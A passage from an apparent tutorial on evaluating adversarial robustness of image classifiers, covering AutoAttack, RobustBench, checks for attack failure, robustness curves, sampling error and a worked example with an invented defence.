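The first is APGD with cross-entropy as the loss. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, which guards against a badly chosen one. It starts with steps of 2ε so that it can explore the whole budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

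The second is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which guards against flat cross-entropy. Writing z for the logits and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest of them, the basic form is

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Suppose a cat photograph gets the logits 8 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for truck. Its DLR loss is −3/7. If a defender multiplies every logit by 100, the predicted labels stay the same, but the probability of cat rounds to exactly 1, and in single-precision arithmetic the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. The DLR loss is still −3/7. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss and tries nine wrong classes.

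The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than the change within ε that gives the highest loss. It uses gradients but sometimes works when gradient masking makes PGD fail. The fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. For all but one network, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten percentage points. For the exception, the original figure was 0.03 points lower and came from an attack with 180 restarts.

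One MNIST network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy on those test images must lie between the two figures, so AutoAttack overestimated it by at most 0.64 percentage points.

### When the attacks disagree

The individual results are often more informative than the combined one. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks, with ε = 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031. The first is by Mądry and colleagues, the next two are by teams led by Pang and Chan, and the last is a k-Winners-Take-All network.

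| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The first row shows the pattern a sound test should produce. The three white-box attacks give results within half a percentage point of each other, and Square Attack, which uses less information, is weaker by about nine points.

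On Pang's network, Square Attack did far better than APGD with cross-entropy. A tester with only those two results should suspect gradient masking or a badly tuned white-box attack. Here the problem was the cross-entropy loss, because APGD reduced accuracy to zero with the DLR loss while still using the network's gradients.

Changing the loss was not enough for the k-Winners-Take-All network, where Square Attack still lowered accuracy more than any white-box attack did. When a black-box attack is the strongest one tried, even the combined figure is probably too high. Thirty restarts of Square Attack later reduced this network's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

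A report can't use high accuracy under a score-based attack to offset a successful white-box attack. Chan's network kept 71% accuracy under Square Attack even though it had almost no robustness.

A transfer attack that beats the white-box attack has the same two possible explanations. Carlini and colleagues advise looking at the images on which only the transfer attack succeeded, to see what they have in common. The tester can also measure the loss along the straight line from the clean image to the successful adversarial example. If the loss rises steadily but PGD never moves that way, the gradient is probably wrong. If the loss first falls, PGD may be stuck at a local optimum, and more restarts could help.

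Raising the perturbation budget until accuracy collapses also tests the attack. On CIFAR-10, changing pixel values by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 already makes most images unrecognisable. If a ten-class classifier still has much more than 10% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, the attack is not working properly.

This check reveals a fault in the attack but doesn't show how much the fault matters at the original budget. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran APGD with no limit on perturbation size against networks from five well-regarded defences, and it failed on two to five of the ten images tried for each. They call the evaluations of these networks unreliable, which seems too strong for at least one, a network by Carmon and colleagues. AutoAttack's DLR and FAB attacks, which work quite differently, left that network with 59.54% and 60.12% accuracy at 8/255,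 and combining all four of AutoAttack's attacks gave 59.53%.

### RobustBench, and where AutoAttack is unsuitable

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. The leaderboard fixes the perturbation budget for each dataset, for example 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet under the l∞ norm. Each entry needs a public paper and a trained model that the organisers can test. If anyone finds a stronger attack on an entry, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy. It marks an evaluation as potentially unreliable when Square Attack, run after the white-box attacks, lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 percentage points.

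The rules exclude classifiers that have generally zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation loop on each input. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works reliably on all of them. Ordinary AutoAttack results are therefore weak evidence that such a defence is robust, although it may be.

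For a randomised defence, Croce and Hein adapted their attack package by averaging each gradient over 20 random draws and judging each Square Attack change by its average effect over 20 draws. They also dropped FAB, because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can undo them. Against ME-Net, which deletes random pixels, this version left 18.2% accuracy with ordinary training, compared with 15% under the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. With adversarial training, the figures were 26.3% and 32%. Neither attack was stronger on both networks, so it makes sense to run both kinds.

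If a defence contains an optimisation loop, computing gradients through the whole defence takes a great deal of computation or is impractical. AutoAttack also isn't designed to avoid rejection. Pintor and colleagues tested one part of the detector from Turning a Weakness into a Strength. APGD with the DLR loss left 68% accuracy, while a repaired PGD attack left 1%. Switching APGD to cross-entropy left only 3%, so the choice of loss mattered a great deal.

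AutoAttack can make a defence look stronger than it is in a transfer test. When the attack fails on the source model, it returns the original image. The tester then submits this clean image to the target and may count a correct label as a successful defence, even though the attack's last attempt might have fooled the target.

Readers can compare a new claim with the leading accuracies. In 2021, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 66.56% robust accuracy at 8/255. *Auto-ART* gives 70.69% for a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues and treats it as the state of the art. But *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks Wang's network fifth on the leaderboard and one by Bartoldson and colleagues first, so the leading figure should be somewhat higher than 70.69%.

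*VanillaBench* (2026) reports a highest robust accuracy of only 64% on CIFAR-10, probably because it covers a different selection of networks. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy also reaches 64%, and one large network is 62.12% accurate under attack and 78.80% accurate on clean images. Where *VanillaBench* could compare a robust CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary one of the same design, the robust one was still 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

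### Testing the attack itself

A failed attack leaves traces in its own records. Pintor and colleagues turned six of these into automatic checks:

| Check | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | the gradient is zero or its computation fails | approximate the problematic step (BPDA) |
| Unstable loss | the loss changes by 10% or more on average within a tiny distance | average over nearby points or random draws |
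| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that was not one | keep the best image |
| Unfinished search | the last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement | use more steps or a larger step size |
| Failed transfer | the image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Failed unlimited attack | no error found even without a budget | change the loss |

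The third fault, which is easy to overlook, is that the attack returns the last image of each run whether or not it is adversarial. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. In the original test of a defence based on random image transformations, the attack had found and then discarded an adversarial example on 33% of the images.

Repairing the faults lowered that defence's accuracy from 32% to 0%. For a k-Winners-Take-All network, accuracy fell from 67% to 9%, and two of the checks still gave warnings. Those warnings were correct, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of such a network to 0%. These tests used 100 images per defence, enough to detect falls this large.

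The checks look for known faults, so passing all six doesn't show that an attack is strong. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test this more directly by planting an error and seeing whether the attack finds it. For each test image, they:

1. draw random images well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge;
2. pass them all through the defended network, without its final layer;
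3. train a new final layer to give the inner images one label and the edge images another, and skip the test image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly;
4. run the original attack on this modified network, starting from the clean image.

Every edge image is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a strong attack should find an error. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds one, and passing requires at least 95%. The tester also tries about as many random images as the attack makes queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, either the planted error is too easy to find or the attack is poor.

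A detector needs two versions of the test. In the first, the attack must find a planted image that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector may reject very little on this artificial task. The second version therefore requires the attack to find a planted image that the detector flags. An attack that passes both is probably taking the detector into account.

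Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. In one evaluation, the attack found the planted error on only 4% of images. Its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 100%, and the defence's accuracy fell from the claimed 60.15% to 1% or less. In another evaluation, of a detector, the original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions of the test. An attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from the claimed 99% to below 12%.

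One of the two flawed evaluations that passed had a bug the test could not expose. Its attack tried to move each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. This cannot happen on the modified network, which labels every clean image correctly.

All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the results show how often the test catches a bad attack but not how often it wrongly rejects a good one. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test even though they broke the defences they targeted, including the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues on the trapdoor defence. A low score is therefore a reason to look for a stronger attack, but it is a poor guide to how far the measured accuracy would fall.

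### Curves instead of single numbers

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested 16 models with a wide range of attacks and found that the ranking of two defences could change with the budget or the number of attack steps. Suppose defence A keeps 80% accuracy at 2/255 and 15% at 8/255, while defence B keeps 74% and 45%. A paper could make either look better by reporting only one budget. Accuracy at one budget can also hide a steep drop at a larger one. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of one network, JEM-10, was 48.0% at 4/255 but 9.9% at 8/255.

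Dong and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against the budget, as *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had proposed. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses the same kind of curve in a later benchmark. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change, such as FAB, gives the whole curve in one run. If the smallest changes it finds for five images are 1, 3, 4, 9 and 12 grey levels, accuracy is 80% at a budget of 2 and 40% at a budget of 8. For PGD, the tester can find each image's smallest successful budget by binary search.

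Dong and colleagues' second curve plots accuracy against the number of steps or queries. If A keeps 60% after 10 steps and 30% after 100, while B keeps 50% and 45%, a test that stops at 10 steps wrongly ranks A above B. Dong and colleagues call a defence that falls to zero after 100 steps more resistant than one that falls to zero after 10. The first does take more steps to break, but an attack can make both defences misclassify every image. To estimate how many images an attack can make a defence misclassify, the tester should look at the accuracy at which the curve flattens.

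A weak attack makes a robustness curve unreliable. Croce and colleagues note that the 2019 benchmark omitted some of the strongest attacks then available and sometimes reported higher robustness for a defence than the defence's own paper did. Some of the crossings between its curves may therefore be due to weak attacks.

### Sampling error

If a fraction p of n randomly chosen images survive, the 95% margin of error is about

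± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a measured accuracy of 39%, the margin is 9.6 percentage points with 100 images, 3.0 with 1,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. This margin does not include errors that the attack missed.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tests on 2,500 images, a quarter of the test set, and leaves FAB out of AutoAttack. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point above those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Chance alone could produce a difference that large with this many images and an accuracy near 70%. The paper tests every network on the same images, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than the individual figures.

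The same applies to two attacks on one defence. Let b be the number of images on which only the first attack succeeds and c the number on which only the second does. Their success rates differ by (b − c)/n, with a margin of

± 1.96 √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Images on which both attacks succeed or both fail drop out of the calculation, so the margin of error is usually smaller than if each attack were tested on its own sample of images.

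### A results table, line by line

As an example, an invented defence rounds each pixel value, passes the result to an adversarially trained network and flags inputs whose suspicion score exceeds a threshold. The tester sets the threshold on separate clean images, then attacks 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 8/255. Every attack tries to get a wrong label accepted, except in the second row.

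| Test | Correct label | Flagged | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% (clean accuracy) | 5% (false positive rate) | 91% |
| PGD on the classifier, ignoring the detector | 31% | 63% | 88% |
| PGD on the classifier and detector | 46% | 20% | 62% |
| SPSA | 44% | 17% | 56% |
| Square Attack | 52% | 21% | 67% |
| Transfer, best settings | 58% | 19% | 72% |
| Adaptive white-box attack | 38% | 9% | 43% |
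| Worst result for each image | 27% | – | 39% |

(Under attack, the "correct label" column is adversarial accuracy.)

The classifier labels 90% of clean images correctly, but the system accepts and correctly labels only 86%, which is DAC minus the flagged share. It accepts a wrong label on another 9%.

PGD run against the classifier alone causes errors on 69% of images, and the detector catches 57 of those 69 percentage points. A paper that reported only this test would give a DAC of 88%, which describes only an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

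When PGD attacks both parts, adversarial accuracy rises from 31% to 46% because the attack now has two goals to meet, but DAC falls to 62%. This attack would look like the weaker of the two if the report gave only adversarial accuracy.

SPSA, which uses only the system's scores, lowers DAC six percentage points further than PGD, the white-box attack. The tester finds 95 images on which only SPSA succeeded and 35 on which only PGD did. The margin of error on the six-point difference is about 2.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The rounding step is the most likely cause.

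Square Attack and transfer attacks both do worse than SPSA and PGD. The warning still stands, because one attack that succeeds where PGD fails is enough to show that PGD is missing errors.

In the adaptive attack, the tester replaces the rounding with the identity when computing gradients and uses the orthogonal method to keep the classifier and detector objectives from interfering with each other. DAC falls to 43%, which is now 13 points lower than under SPSA, as expected with full access. Doubling the steps lowers DAC by less than a point, and at ε = 128/255 DAC falls to 3%, so the attack seems to be working properly.

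Each image is scored by its worst result. On 61% of images, at least one test produced a wrong label that the system accepted, so DAC is 39%, with a sampling margin of three points. The classifier was right under every attack on 27% of images. On the remaining 12%, at least one attack caused an error, but the detector flagged every error.

Tramèr's stricter measure also counts a flagged clean image as a failure. Up to 5% of the images could be in both groups, so the result would be between 34% and 39%. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget without rejecting any images, so these results give no reason to prefer the new defence.
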